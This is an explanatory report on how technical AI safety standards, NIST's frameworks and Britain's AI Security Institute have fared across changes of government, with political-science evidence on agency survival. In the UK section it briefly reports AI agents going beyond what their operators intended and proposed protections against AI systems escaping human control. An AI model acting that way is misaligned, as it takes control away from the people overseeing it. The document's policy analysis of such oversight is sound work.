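# Making technical AI safety standards durable across changes of government

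## What these standards are and how a new government can change them

Technical AI safety standards are published documents and methods that explain how to assess, test or reduce the risks of an AI system. Some bind companies by law, but most are voluntary. Governments began producing many of them in 2023 and 2024, and several also set up their own testing bodies. By the end of 2026, the White House had changed party, Britain had changed government, and Canada, South Korea and Japan had each changed leader. The new leaders kept some of what they inherited, changed some and dropped the rest.

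A risk management framework is a general procedure for an organisation that builds or uses AI. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), first published in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce. A bank that follows it before using AI to screen loan applications would write down who is responsible for the system, what harms it could cause, how to measure them and what to do about them.

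Evaluation guidance is narrower advice on how to test what a model can do and how to report the result. For example, it may recommend stating how many attempts a model had at each question. A model usually scores higher with ten attempts than with one, so readers can't compare two scores without knowing the number of attempts behind each. NIST has issued drafts of this kind of guidance since 2024.

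An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches how to test them, usually without power to regulate. Britain founded one in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States has a counterpart inside NIST.

### What a standard rests on

How easily a new government can remove any of these depends partly on the legal instrument behind it. The table is ordered from easiest to hardest to undo.

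| Instrument | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial decision | The minister or a successor | A letter or an announcement |
| Executive order (US) | Any later president | A signature |
| Budget line | The legislature | Leaving it out of the next budget |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it | In the US, usually public notice, a comment period and reasons that a court can review |
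| Statute | The legislature | A new act |
| International agreement | The government, by withdrawing | Notice to the partners, often a waiting period, and some loss of reputation |

The order is approximate. A budget line lapses unless legislators renew it, so even a body with a firmer legal basis can lose its funding without any repeal. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, its own advisory office on science, by statute in 1972. In 1995 a new majority stopped funding the office and it closed, although the founding act was not repealed.

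Successive presidents can reverse each other's executive orders. In one example from the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in April 1992 to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, and George W. Bush later revoked Clinton's order.

A statute protects a standard best where new laws are hard to pass. A US repeal has to get through both chambers of Congress and past the president, whereas a British or Canadian government with a majority can usually repeal its predecessor's act. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) cites Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell's argument that politicians in two-party parliamentary systems cannot rely much on formal structure, and do better to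 deliver benefits early, spread them widely and organise the people who gain.

International agreements come last because a government that leaves one has to deal with other governments as well as opponents at home. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, followed 7,966 US agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 and found that treaties, which need two-thirds of the Senate, lasted longer than comparable agreements that need only simple majorities in both chambers. In reply, Koremenos (2019) questioned whether how long an agreement lasts is a good measure of commitment. The finding also concerns binding agreements, whereas a joint statement by safety institutes is not binding and is no firmer in law than a ministerial decision.

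### Changing a standard without abolishing it

Repeal attracts attention, but a new government has at least seven quieter options. It can rewrite the standards document or rename the office to mark a new purpose. It can cut the office's budget, or leave the director's post and other posts empty. It can let the office keep working but stop it from publishing, so that nobody outside can use the results. It can also give the next important task to someone else, or move the office's work to another department whose head has other priorities.

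Partial change is common. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents alter executive orders, presidents later changed half of all orders from 1949 to 2013: they revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some overlap. Fewer than 1% of amendments essentially rewrote the order. Governments can also reorganise agencies, and *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every Swedish executive agency between 1960 and 2014, argues that they often do so to remove protections that earlier governments built in.

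A single verdict of "survived" would hide most of this, so three tests are useful. A body or document survives in name if it still exists, even under a new label, and in text if its content is unchanged. An institute survives in function if it still tests models, and a document does if people still use it for its original purpose. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), writing about British agencies, draw a related distinction between ending an agency and ending a policy.

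In a hypothetical case, a ministry runs a Model Testing Office, whose forty staff test six models a year using the methods in their own handbook. A new minister praises the office and leaves the handbook online unchanged, but freezes hiring. Two years later, twelve staff remain, and they write briefings on trade policy. The office and its handbook still exist, but the staff have not tested a model for a year.

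Suppose the minister had instead closed the office and moved its staff to the national measurement laboratory, where they test eight models a year under a revised handbook. The office would be gone and the text would have changed, but the function would be intact. Newspapers would probably report that only this second minister had ended the programme.

### What political scientists have measured

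Of 426 US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of that period, according to Lewis (2002) in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. That is 59%, though the article gives 62%. Scholars had long assumed that agencies almost never end, and Herbert Kaufman's 1976 count seemed to support them, with only 27 of 421 US agencies ended. But Kaufman counted only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that were both created and ended between those years.

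Lewis then estimated what raised the hazard, which is the chance that an existing agency ends at a given moment. Having a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created raised the hazard by about 67%. A switch in control of both the White House and Congress from one party to the other more than tripled it, raising it by 236%. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

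The 2004 article examined which protections against presidential control help agencies last longer. Agencies created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last fifteen years. Lewis also reports a gain of 20 to 30 points over fifty years, but that is hard to reconcile with the article's own coefficients, which imply at most about 14 points over any period, so the fifteen-year figure is safer. By the same coefficients, requiring the leadership to include both parties was associated with an agency lasting about three times as long, and exemption from the White House's normal budget review with it lasting about four times as long. Fixed terms for agency heads were associated with agencies lasting only about one and a half times as long, and the evidence for this was weaker.

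The proposed explanation is that opinion in Congress changes more slowly than control of the presidency, so an agency sheltered from presidents keeps producing work that Congress can accept. Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies to test this link with, and so assumed it.

The pattern is similar in Britain, despite its different political system. In *The politics of agency death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016) studied UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and concluded that "politics trumps performance" and that ministers made their mark by terminating agencies their predecessors had created. This suggests that a reshuffle can put an agency at risk even without an election.

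Sharece Thrower has done the central work on executive orders. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) analysed revocations between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's lifespan depends on both the order itself and the later political climate. Orders made during conflict between the president and Congress last longer, and Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes this to higher quality and wider consensus.

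*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) corrected these data and extended them to January 2021. Presidents had revoked 26% of the orders by then. The baseline chance of revocation in the following presidential term was 11%. It rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 points if the order dated from a time when one party held both the White House and Congress. Presidents revoked 21% of orders with effects that are hard to reverse, such as a land sale or the release of secret records, compared with 30% of the others.

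These estimates are less reliable than they appear. Lowande and Poznansky show in the supplement to their article that Thrower's effects change in size and even sign depending on the control variables, although the effect of disagreement between presidents holds up best. They also note that a single 1986 Reagan order, which cleared away obsolete orders, accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's original data. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* puts average yearly reversals at 7.8% after a change of party and 7.1% without one, and suggests that most orders are too routine to be worth fighting over. An order on a new and disputed technology is not routine, so these averages probably understate its risk of reversal.

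Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examines areas of US policy that include airline deregulation, emissions trading and government procurement. Patashnik argues that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement of interests and create a new political dynamic. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, notes that these reforms were made on behalf of the general public, without powerful interest groups behind them. That makes them a fair comparison for AI testing, whose beneficiaries are also scattered. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) describes the usual mechanism, in which people with a stake in a new law organise to defend it, making it harder to reverse. This evidence comes from case studies, so there are no effect sizes to compare with Lewis's.

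### How far this applies to a small technical office

Lewis left out advisory and research bodies, along with any office too small for the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory. Both exclusions would probably have covered a testing team inside NIST. The data also track organisational structure but not function. An agency that only changes its name counts as surviving, so the data would not show the two renamings of the US testing centre since 2025.

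Another difficulty is that the oldest AI safety institutes are only about three years old. Lewis's published coefficients imply that an agency with no other special protection has roughly an 80% chance of lasting three years without a statute and an 88% chance with one. Even a real difference of that size would be very hard to detect in a handful of countries.

So these findings probably carry over in direction but not in size. Some individual cases are more comparable. Republicans targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department in 1994. As Lewis recounts, the Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey, which kept operating, as it had since 1879.

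An older case shows that technical work can make an agency political enemies. The Eisenhower administration closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose job was measurement, after the bureau's cotton price predictions had angered members of Congress and its community survey in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives. A testing institute that reports unwelcome results about a favoured company could run into the same trouble. It would also lack a regulatory role. Lewis estimated that agencies with such a role had a 48% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies.

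### Design features that might help

A body or standard has a statutory basis when an act of the legislature creates or requires it, so that only another act can abolish it. Lewis's results suggest that this helps bodies survive, at least in name and in the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment had a statutory basis but still stopped functioning.

International anchoring ties a national standard to a treaty, an international standard or a network of foreign institutes. These ties vary so much in strength that knowing a standard is anchored is a poor guide to whether it will last. Industry adoption means companies use the standard in their own procedures, contracts or certifications. This feature is closest to Patashnik's argument, because a firm that has trained its staff on a framework has a reason to resist its withdrawal. The firm can also keep using the published text after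 the government loses interest.

National security framing presents the work as a defence against hostile states, terrorism or cyberattack, rather than as a response to concerns such as discrimination. This may protect an institute's budget but narrow the range of risks it studies, so the work could be more likely to survive in name but less likely to keep its original text. A standard with narrow technical content contains only methods of measurement and no positions on contested social questions.

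The last feature is support from more than one party, visible in votes, jointly sponsored bills or public commitments. Thrower's finding on orders made amid conflict and Lewis's on party-balanced leadership both suggest that such support makes standards more durable, though neither study measured it directly.

These features tend to occur together. A narrow technical standard attracts support from both parties more easily, which gives a bill a better chance of becoming a statute. Six countries and the European Union are too few cases to separate the effects statistically. They can still show that a feature is not necessary if a standard lasted without it, or not sufficient if a standard fell despite having it.

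## From the Cybersecurity Framework to the AI Risk Management Framework, 2013 to 2023

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing cybersecurity risks, is the longest-running American precedent for AI standards. The White House has changed party three times since the first version appeared in 2014, and no president has withdrawn the framework. NIST later reused much of its design for the AI Risk Management Framework.

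### Two executive orders and a statute

The Cybersecurity Framework began as a substitute for legislation. Bills to protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids, had failed in the Congress of 2011 and 2012, and the Congressional Research Service describes the order that followed as an attempt to address the problem without new legislation. Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary framework and a year to finish it. NIST had to hold an open public review and use existing industry standards as far as possible. The order gave agencies no new power to regulate.

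NIST finished on time, after a year of meetings around the country. Stine, Quill and Witte (2014) introduced version 1.0 in a NIST bulletin that February. The framework had five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A water utility, for example, would list its computers and pumps, restrict who can control them, watch for intruders, plan its response to an attack and practise restoring service. Companies had helped write the text, and much of it described what good security teams already did, which probably made it easier to adopt.

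At this stage, any later president could have ended the project by signing an order. Congress reduced that risk in December 2014 by passing the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 (Public Law 113–274). Both chambers passed it on the same day, although Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate. The act requires NIST to support a voluntary, industry-led set of cybersecurity standards "on an ongoing basis". Congress also reused Obama's wording, including the phrase "prioritized, flexible, repeatable, performance-based, and cost-effective approach".

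However, the act does not name the framework or authorise extra money. Congress secured the task, but NIST could have replaced the document with a quite different one and still complied. The act also made it less risky for companies to take part. When they give NIST information for this work, agencies may not use it to regulate anyone.

Donald Trump then went further than the act required. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13800* (2017), "each agency head shall use" the framework "or any successor document" and report within 90 days on plans for doing so. Trump's order also relied on Obama's 2013 order, directing help to the infrastructure operators that officials had identified under it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the proposals in Trump's order echoed those of the previous administration.

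The statute doesn't explain this step, because it put no duty on other agencies. A White House statement at the time presented the order as applying "the same high standards recommended for private industry" across government. That argument works only if the standard is respected in industry, so adoption by companies probably helped. The subject also helped, because both presidents treated cyberattacks as a national security threat.

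The words "or any successor document" make Trump's order apply to whichever edition is current, so nobody had to amend it when NIST issued version 2.0 in February 2024, under Joe Biden. Gartner, a research company, lists the main changes in the new version as a sixth function, Govern, and a wider scope that covers organisations of every type and size.

The framework has therefore kept its name and function, while NIST has rewritten the text. It was still in use in the second Trump administration. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST guide released in draft that October, builds on version 2.0 and all six of its functions. Gregory Witte had also co-written the 2014 bulletin.

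### How many companies use it

By early 2016, 30% of US organisations used the framework, according to a Gartner estimate in NIST's *Cybersecurity "Rosetta Stone" Celebrates Two Years of Success*. Gartner expected 50% by 2020. NIST named Bank of America, Apple, Intel and the insurer AIG among the users, and said Italy had based its national guidelines on the framework. ISACA, a professional association, was already selling a course and a certification in it.

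Better evidence comes from annual reports, because US regulators now require listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risk. *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, by Handler, Lapitskaya and colleagues, covers the 2024 filings of 97 companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US firms. Of these, 51 mentioned the framework, more than mentioned any other. Hyperproof, a compliance software company, found it in 29% of more than 2,000 filings, which suggests that smaller firms use or mention it less.

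Some companies wrote that their programme "aligns with" the framework, and others only that the framework "informed" it. Neither phrase shows how many of the framework's recommendations a company follows.

JD Supra, a legal news site, reported a survey that asked 338 IT and security professionals why their organisations had adopted the framework. Best practice was the most common reason, at 70%, but 29% said a business partner required it and 28% said a federal contract did. The business partners' requirements matter most for durability, because a bank that writes the framework into its suppliers' contracts will go on enforcing those contracts whoever is president.

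The government knew little about adoption of the framework. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) that the responsible agencies had measured adoption in only three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. They had taken first steps toward measuring it in four more sectors and no steps in the other nine. GAO had made nine recommendations on this in 2018, and most agencies had still not acted on them.

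In one encouraging result, the Environmental Protection Agency found that 146 water utilities had increased their use of the recommended controls by about 32%. But these utilities had asked for the agency's help, so they were probably keener than most to adopt the controls.

### From Trump's 2019 order to the National AI Initiative Act

Federal work on AI standards also began with an executive order. The Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that Trump's Executive Order 13859 of 2019 directed agencies to review their regulatory authorities over AI. In 2020, the White House budget office asked each agency for a plan by May 2021. That deadline fell four months after Trump left office, so few agencies had much reason to hurry. Only the Department of Health and Human Services seems to have answered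 in detail.

The part of the 2019 order that required NIST to write a plan for federal work on AI technical standards lasted better. NIST names that plan among the origins of the AI RMF.

Congress provided the firmer mandate in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which was a division of that year's defence authorisation act, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Trump vetoed the defence bill over provisions unrelated to AI. Two-thirds of each chamber voted to override him, and the bill became law on 1 January 2021, nineteen days before Biden took office. Members of both parties therefore voted for the AI provisions, although most may have paid them little attention because they were part of a defence bill.

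In title 15, section 278h-1(c) of the U.S. Code, Congress required NIST's director to work to develop, and periodically update, "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". It allowed two years to develop the framework.

NIST drafted the framework in public during the first half of Biden's term. It issued a request for information in 2021, then published a concept paper and two drafts, taking comments on each. It also held three workshops and many smaller meetings. Version 1.0 came out on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the two-year deadline. Andrew Burt, the founder of an AI law firm, told AIwire that the framework could well define the standard legal approach to AI risk (*NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework*, 2023). Several states have since cited it in their laws.

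### How the AI RMF works

The first part of the framework describes what makes an AI system trustworthy. NIST lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure, and able to withstand attacks and faults
- accountable and transparent
- understandable, both in how it works and in what its results mean
- protective of privacy
- fair, with harmful bias managed

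The second part, the Core, sets out what an organisation should do. It has four functions:

| Function | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and decides how much risk to accept |
| Map | Describes the system, its purpose, its setting and the people it could affect |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks the risks |
| Manage | Decides what to do about each risk, acts and keeps watching |

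Govern applies to everything the organisation does with AI, while the other three functions usually apply to one system at a time. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short statement of an intended result. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve these results.

Suppose a bank wants a model to screen personal loan applications. The model will estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting and recommend refusal when the estimate is too high.

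Under Govern, the bank's board decides how much risk it will accept and makes the head of consumer lending responsible for the model. It also decides who may switch the model off and what the supplier must disclose about how it built the model.

Under Map, the bank's staff write down what the model is for and where it could fail. They notice that the training data contain few people with short credit histories, such as recent immigrants and young adults. They also note that the data come from years of low interest rates, so the model may misjudge borrowers when rates are high. At this point the bank can still decide the model is a bad idea and stop.

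Under Measure, the staff run the model on 5,000 old loans, of which customers repaid 4,600. Among those who repaid, 600 had short credit histories, and the model would have refused 126 of them, or 21%. It would have refused 280 of the other 4,000, or 7%. The average for all 4,600, about 9%, would have hidden this difference.

The test is incomplete because the bank has repayment records only for loans it made, so the staff can't tell which of the people it turned away would have repaid. They also test other characteristics on the list, for instance by checking whether the model's stated reasons for a refusal match what drove the score, and whether an outsider could extract customers' data.

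Under Manage, the bank decides what to do about the gap. It sends every refusal of a person with a short credit history to a loan officer, and it adds records of rent payments to the model's data. In a new test, the refusal rate for people with short histories who repaid falls from 21% to 12%. The change makes the model fairer but reduces privacy somewhat, because the bank now holds more personal data. It sets up monthly checks and an appeals process, and agrees to suspend the model if defaults run well above its forecasts.

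The bank must decide whether 12% against 7% is good enough, since the AI RMF sets no pass mark or level of acceptable risk. Two banks could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model, although both would have a record of how they decided. This flexibility makes the framework easy to adopt, but it also makes adoption alone weak evidence of safety.

These steps are familiar in banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has written a guide for its examiners on what it calls "super intelligence", including its use in credit decisions. The guide covers permitted use, risk classification, human control, testing and performance monitoring (OCC, 2026), so a bank with the records described above would have much of the material ready.

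Organisations adapt the framework through profiles. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2025 defines a profile as an implementation of the functions, categories and subcategories "for a specific setting or application". The bank could write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then work through the differences. NIST also publishes profiles for others to use. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in its policy database, mentions one for generative AI.

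### What the statute fixes and what it leaves open

Congress required a framework and listed some of what it must include. NIST chose most of the framework's content, including the four functions.

| Subject | What section 278h-1(c) fixes | What it leaves to NIST and its political superiors |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | NIST must work on a voluntary framework | Its title, length and structure |
| Updates | They must be periodic | How often, and how much to change |
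| Definitions | The framework must define aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, privacy, fairness, bias and ethics | The wording of each definition |
| Methods | It must offer standards and practices for developing systems, assessing them and reducing risks | Which ones, and how demanding they are |
| Case studies | It must provide some | Which cases, and how many |
| Outside standards | It must incorporate voluntary consensus standards and align with international ones "as appropriate" | Which standards, and when alignment is appropriate |
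| Products | It must not require particular technology products or services | Nothing |
| Consultation | NIST must collaborate with public and private organisations | Whether to publish drafts and take comments |

Obama ordered an open public review of the Cybersecurity Framework, but the AI clause doesn't require one (last row). NIST chose to publish a concept paper and two drafts of the AI RMF, but a later director could revise the framework after talking to only a few companies and agencies.

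A new administration can also change the wording, because NIST's director reports to the secretary of commerce, who reports to the president. Version 1.0 includes much that Congress did not ask for. Its executive summary warns that AI can worsen "inequitable" outcomes, describes the framework as "rights-preserving" and discusses sustainability and harm to the planet. The Cybersecurity Framework had much less language of this kind for a new government to object to.

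In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of those subjects is on the statutory list, so the instruction needed no vote in Congress. NIST could define fairness and bias narrowly, but it could not drop them without ignoring the statute, which lists both.

NIST's funding for this work is less secure than its duty to do it. In the same section of the U.S. Code, Congress authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, and set no figure for later years. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress decides the actual sum in each year's budget. NIST must still update the framework now that the authorisation has run out, but a small budget could leave it few people to do so.

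The AI RMF has also lacked an equivalent of Trump's 2017 order. According to Holistic AI, a software company, a bipartisan bill first introduced in 2023 would have required federal agencies to use the framework, except for national security systems. Congress did not pass it. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, proposed a similar requirement in the House in May 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

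The 2025 amendment defines the framework as NIST's published document "or any successor document", much as Trump's order did for cybersecurity. That wording would require agencies to follow whatever NIST published next, including a version that a new administration had rewritten. A law that named the January 2023 edition would keep that text in force, but agencies would then be managing new AI systems with a guide that predates most of them.

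## The United Kingdom: an institute without a statute, 2023 to 2026

Parliament has never legislated for Britain's AI Security Institute, whereas Congress required the AI RMF by law. The institute is a team of civil servants that ministers can move, rename or disband. Even so, it has lasted under three prime ministers from two parties and has about three times as many technical staff as in 2024.

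### Two changes of government

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, and later named it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and neither creating the taskforce nor converting it required legislation.

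Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute, which continued its testing. That December, the AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and its US counterpart published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model.

The second change came without an election, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. The next day, Burnham abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account, reports complaints from the technology industry that the reorganisation would distract officials for at least a year.

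The institute ended up closer to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet issued on 22 July, put the institute under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Burnham also let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet.

The institute's leaders changed too. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up that full-time post in September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

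### The promised bill

Sunak's government decided not to rush into legislation. It left AI to existing regulators and relied on companies to voluntarily give the institute early access to their models.

Labour went further in its 2024 manifesto, committing to binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, ministers said they would seek to establish such legislation, but they listed no AI bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a law would come within a year, making the companies' testing agreements binding and turning the institute into a more independent public body.

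Ministers then became vaguer. In July 2025, Clark (2025) answered a written parliamentary question about statutory powers for the institute without committing to any, and said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. That October, when a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025) described the institute's research instead. The year's legislation, as summarised in DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026), included a data act and a cybersecurity bill but no bill on frontier models.

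The cybersecurity bill has since become the main route for AI measures. It would require suppliers to essential services such as hospitals and utilities to meet security standards and report incidents. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) listed measures ministers would consider adding to the bill and the rules around it. These included ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses, and protection for essential services against AI systems that escape human control.

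These measures would be useful but narrower than the 2024 promise. None would let the institute demand a model from a developer. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) confirmed in November that the institute had no such power and relied on developers' goodwill.

Burnham came closer to the original promise on 30 November, when the prime minister set out four principles to a committee of MPs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). People should stay in control of AI, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham offered these principles as the start of an international conversation, and no British bill accompanied them. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually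 do about AI risks?*, reports that he wants major safeguards before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

### From "safety" to "security"

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would continue to study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the danger of AI systems causing harm without a person directing them.

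Kyle also added a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly.

Some observers thought the new name meant a narrower job. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* argued that "safety" also covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. Kyle replied that the institute's work "won't change".

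That answer is hard to reconcile with the letter, at least on bias. But the AI Security Institute has not retreated to cybersecurity, although critics feared it would. In mid-2026 its listed research areas still included human influence, the resilience of society, whether AI systems behave as intended, and how to control them if they don't. In June 2026 it published RealityTest, which tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask.

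Work on bias was therefore the clearest loss. Kyle assigned it to other DSIT programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but DSIT was broken up 17 months later. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the break-up does not mention those programmes.

### Money, staff and output

The institute has kept all but one word of its name, but part of its remit has changed. The published figures on its function are incomplete, but most of them indicate growth.

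| Year | Money | Technical staff | Models tested | Publications and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100m to start the taskforce | No figure | Testing began in November | Plans for the new institute |
| 2024 | No separate figure | Over 30 in May | Five in the first public results | Inspect; evaluation of o1 |
| 2025 | £240m promised in June for later years | No figure | Over 30 in total by December | Research agenda; *Frontier AI Trends Report* |
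| 2026 | £66m a year | Over 100 by March | No new total | Engineering Playbook; RealityTest; study of test budgets |

The £240 million came from the government's 2025 spending review, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. It was part of £2 billion for AI, which Highways Magazine says covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's share is spread over the same years, it averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million a year the institute states on its website.

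A flat budget may buy less testing over time. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July briefing in which the institute's researchers warned that low-budget tests can underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails to break into a system with a small computing budget might succeed with a larger one, so the most informative tests may be expensive.

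The institute tested more than 30 advanced models in the two years after November 2023, or roughly 15 a year, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). DSIT's report for 2025–26 gives the same figure, which could be mistaken for a single year's total.

The institute released Inspect, its free testing software, in May 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, chooses which tools the model may use and defines what counts as success. Inspect then runs the model and records its attempts and scores. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

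The best evidence that the UK institute works comes from system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and how they tested it. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found several vulnerabilities credited to the institute in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models. Neither company credited the US centre with any in these cards. Companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, so these credits are more convincing than the government's praise of its own institute.

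Ministers also use the results. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September that, according to the institute's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. On 29 November, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, although they were highly uncertain. Burnham read this to MPs the next day and cited the letter as one of the reasons for the four principles.

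Some of the record is less flattering to the institute. In the September statement, Narayan listed the institute among the organisations that had reported AI agents going beyond what their operators intended. The Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute took almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting, then offered a date when members were away.

### How the budget compares with the US centre's

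Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had almost six times the funding of the US centre and more than three times the staff. In November the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), carried by ABC News, put the UK budget at about eight times the US one. The two funding comparisons differ mostly in how they treat a loan.

Congress gave the US centre $10 million for the year. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Transformer included half the loan and estimated the year's total at about $15 million, while the Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress.

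| British budget, at $1.33 to the pound | Compared with $15m | Compared with $10m |
|---|---|---|
| £66m, the institute's own figure ($88m) | 5.9 times | 8.8 times |
| £60m, the average under the spending review ($80m) | 5.3 times | 8.0 times |

Transformer's "almost six times" therefore matches the £66 million figure with the loan included. The Associated Press's figure of an eighth matches the £60 million average without the loan, although the Associated Press may have rounded. Six is the better ratio for comparing what each body could spend in 2026. Because the loan runs out, eight or nine is better for comparing what each can count on in later years.

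Neither ratio includes computing power. The UK institute has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, but shares them with other users. The staff comparison is rougher, since Transformer doesn't say whether its figure covers all staff or only technical staff.

### Why the institute has lasted

The institute's survival in name needs little explanation, since Lewis estimates that most US agencies without a statute also last at least three years. Its growth and its move closer to the prime minister are more surprising.

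Both main parties supported the institute from early on. In the same session with MPs, Burnham credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset". De Zoete, one of its two directors under Labour, was Sunak's adviser on AI. James and colleagues found that British ministers tend to close agencies their predecessors created, so this continuity is unusual, but it did not extend to the bill.

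The government announced the multi-year funding in June 2025, so it cannot explain what happened in 2024. It may have helped in 2026, but funding alone would not have saved a programme the new prime minister disliked. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) recounts that Burnham scrapped the plan for a national digital ID in his first week, even though that plan also had funds set aside. Burnham had opposed an earlier, compulsory version of the plan, whereas the institute had no comparable opponent at the top of government.

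The growth in staff also gives ministers a reason to keep the institute. In 2024 it had a team of about 30, which would have been easy to disperse. Today it has more than 100 people, who would be harder to replace, particularly because the government pays less than private employers. However, this growth doesn't explain why Labour kept the institute in the first place.

The institute's links to the security agencies date back to the taskforce, whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ in 2023. By 2025 the institute was working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and a former GCHQ official then became its director. These links make the institute useful to ministers for reasons that have little to do with party politics. Burnham told MPs that the cyber centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than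 in the previous six months combined.

Companies benefit from free expert testing before release, and DSIT says the institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers. The system cards of 2026, published well after the first change of government, are the clearest evidence that companies value the results. But their cooperation has proved fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked US companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days.

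Party support and the security links fit the timing best, because both were in place before either change of government. One institute isn't enough evidence to tell which mattered more. The two overlap, since work on weapons and cyberattacks is easier for both parties to support than work on bias.

### What a hostile government could do in a day

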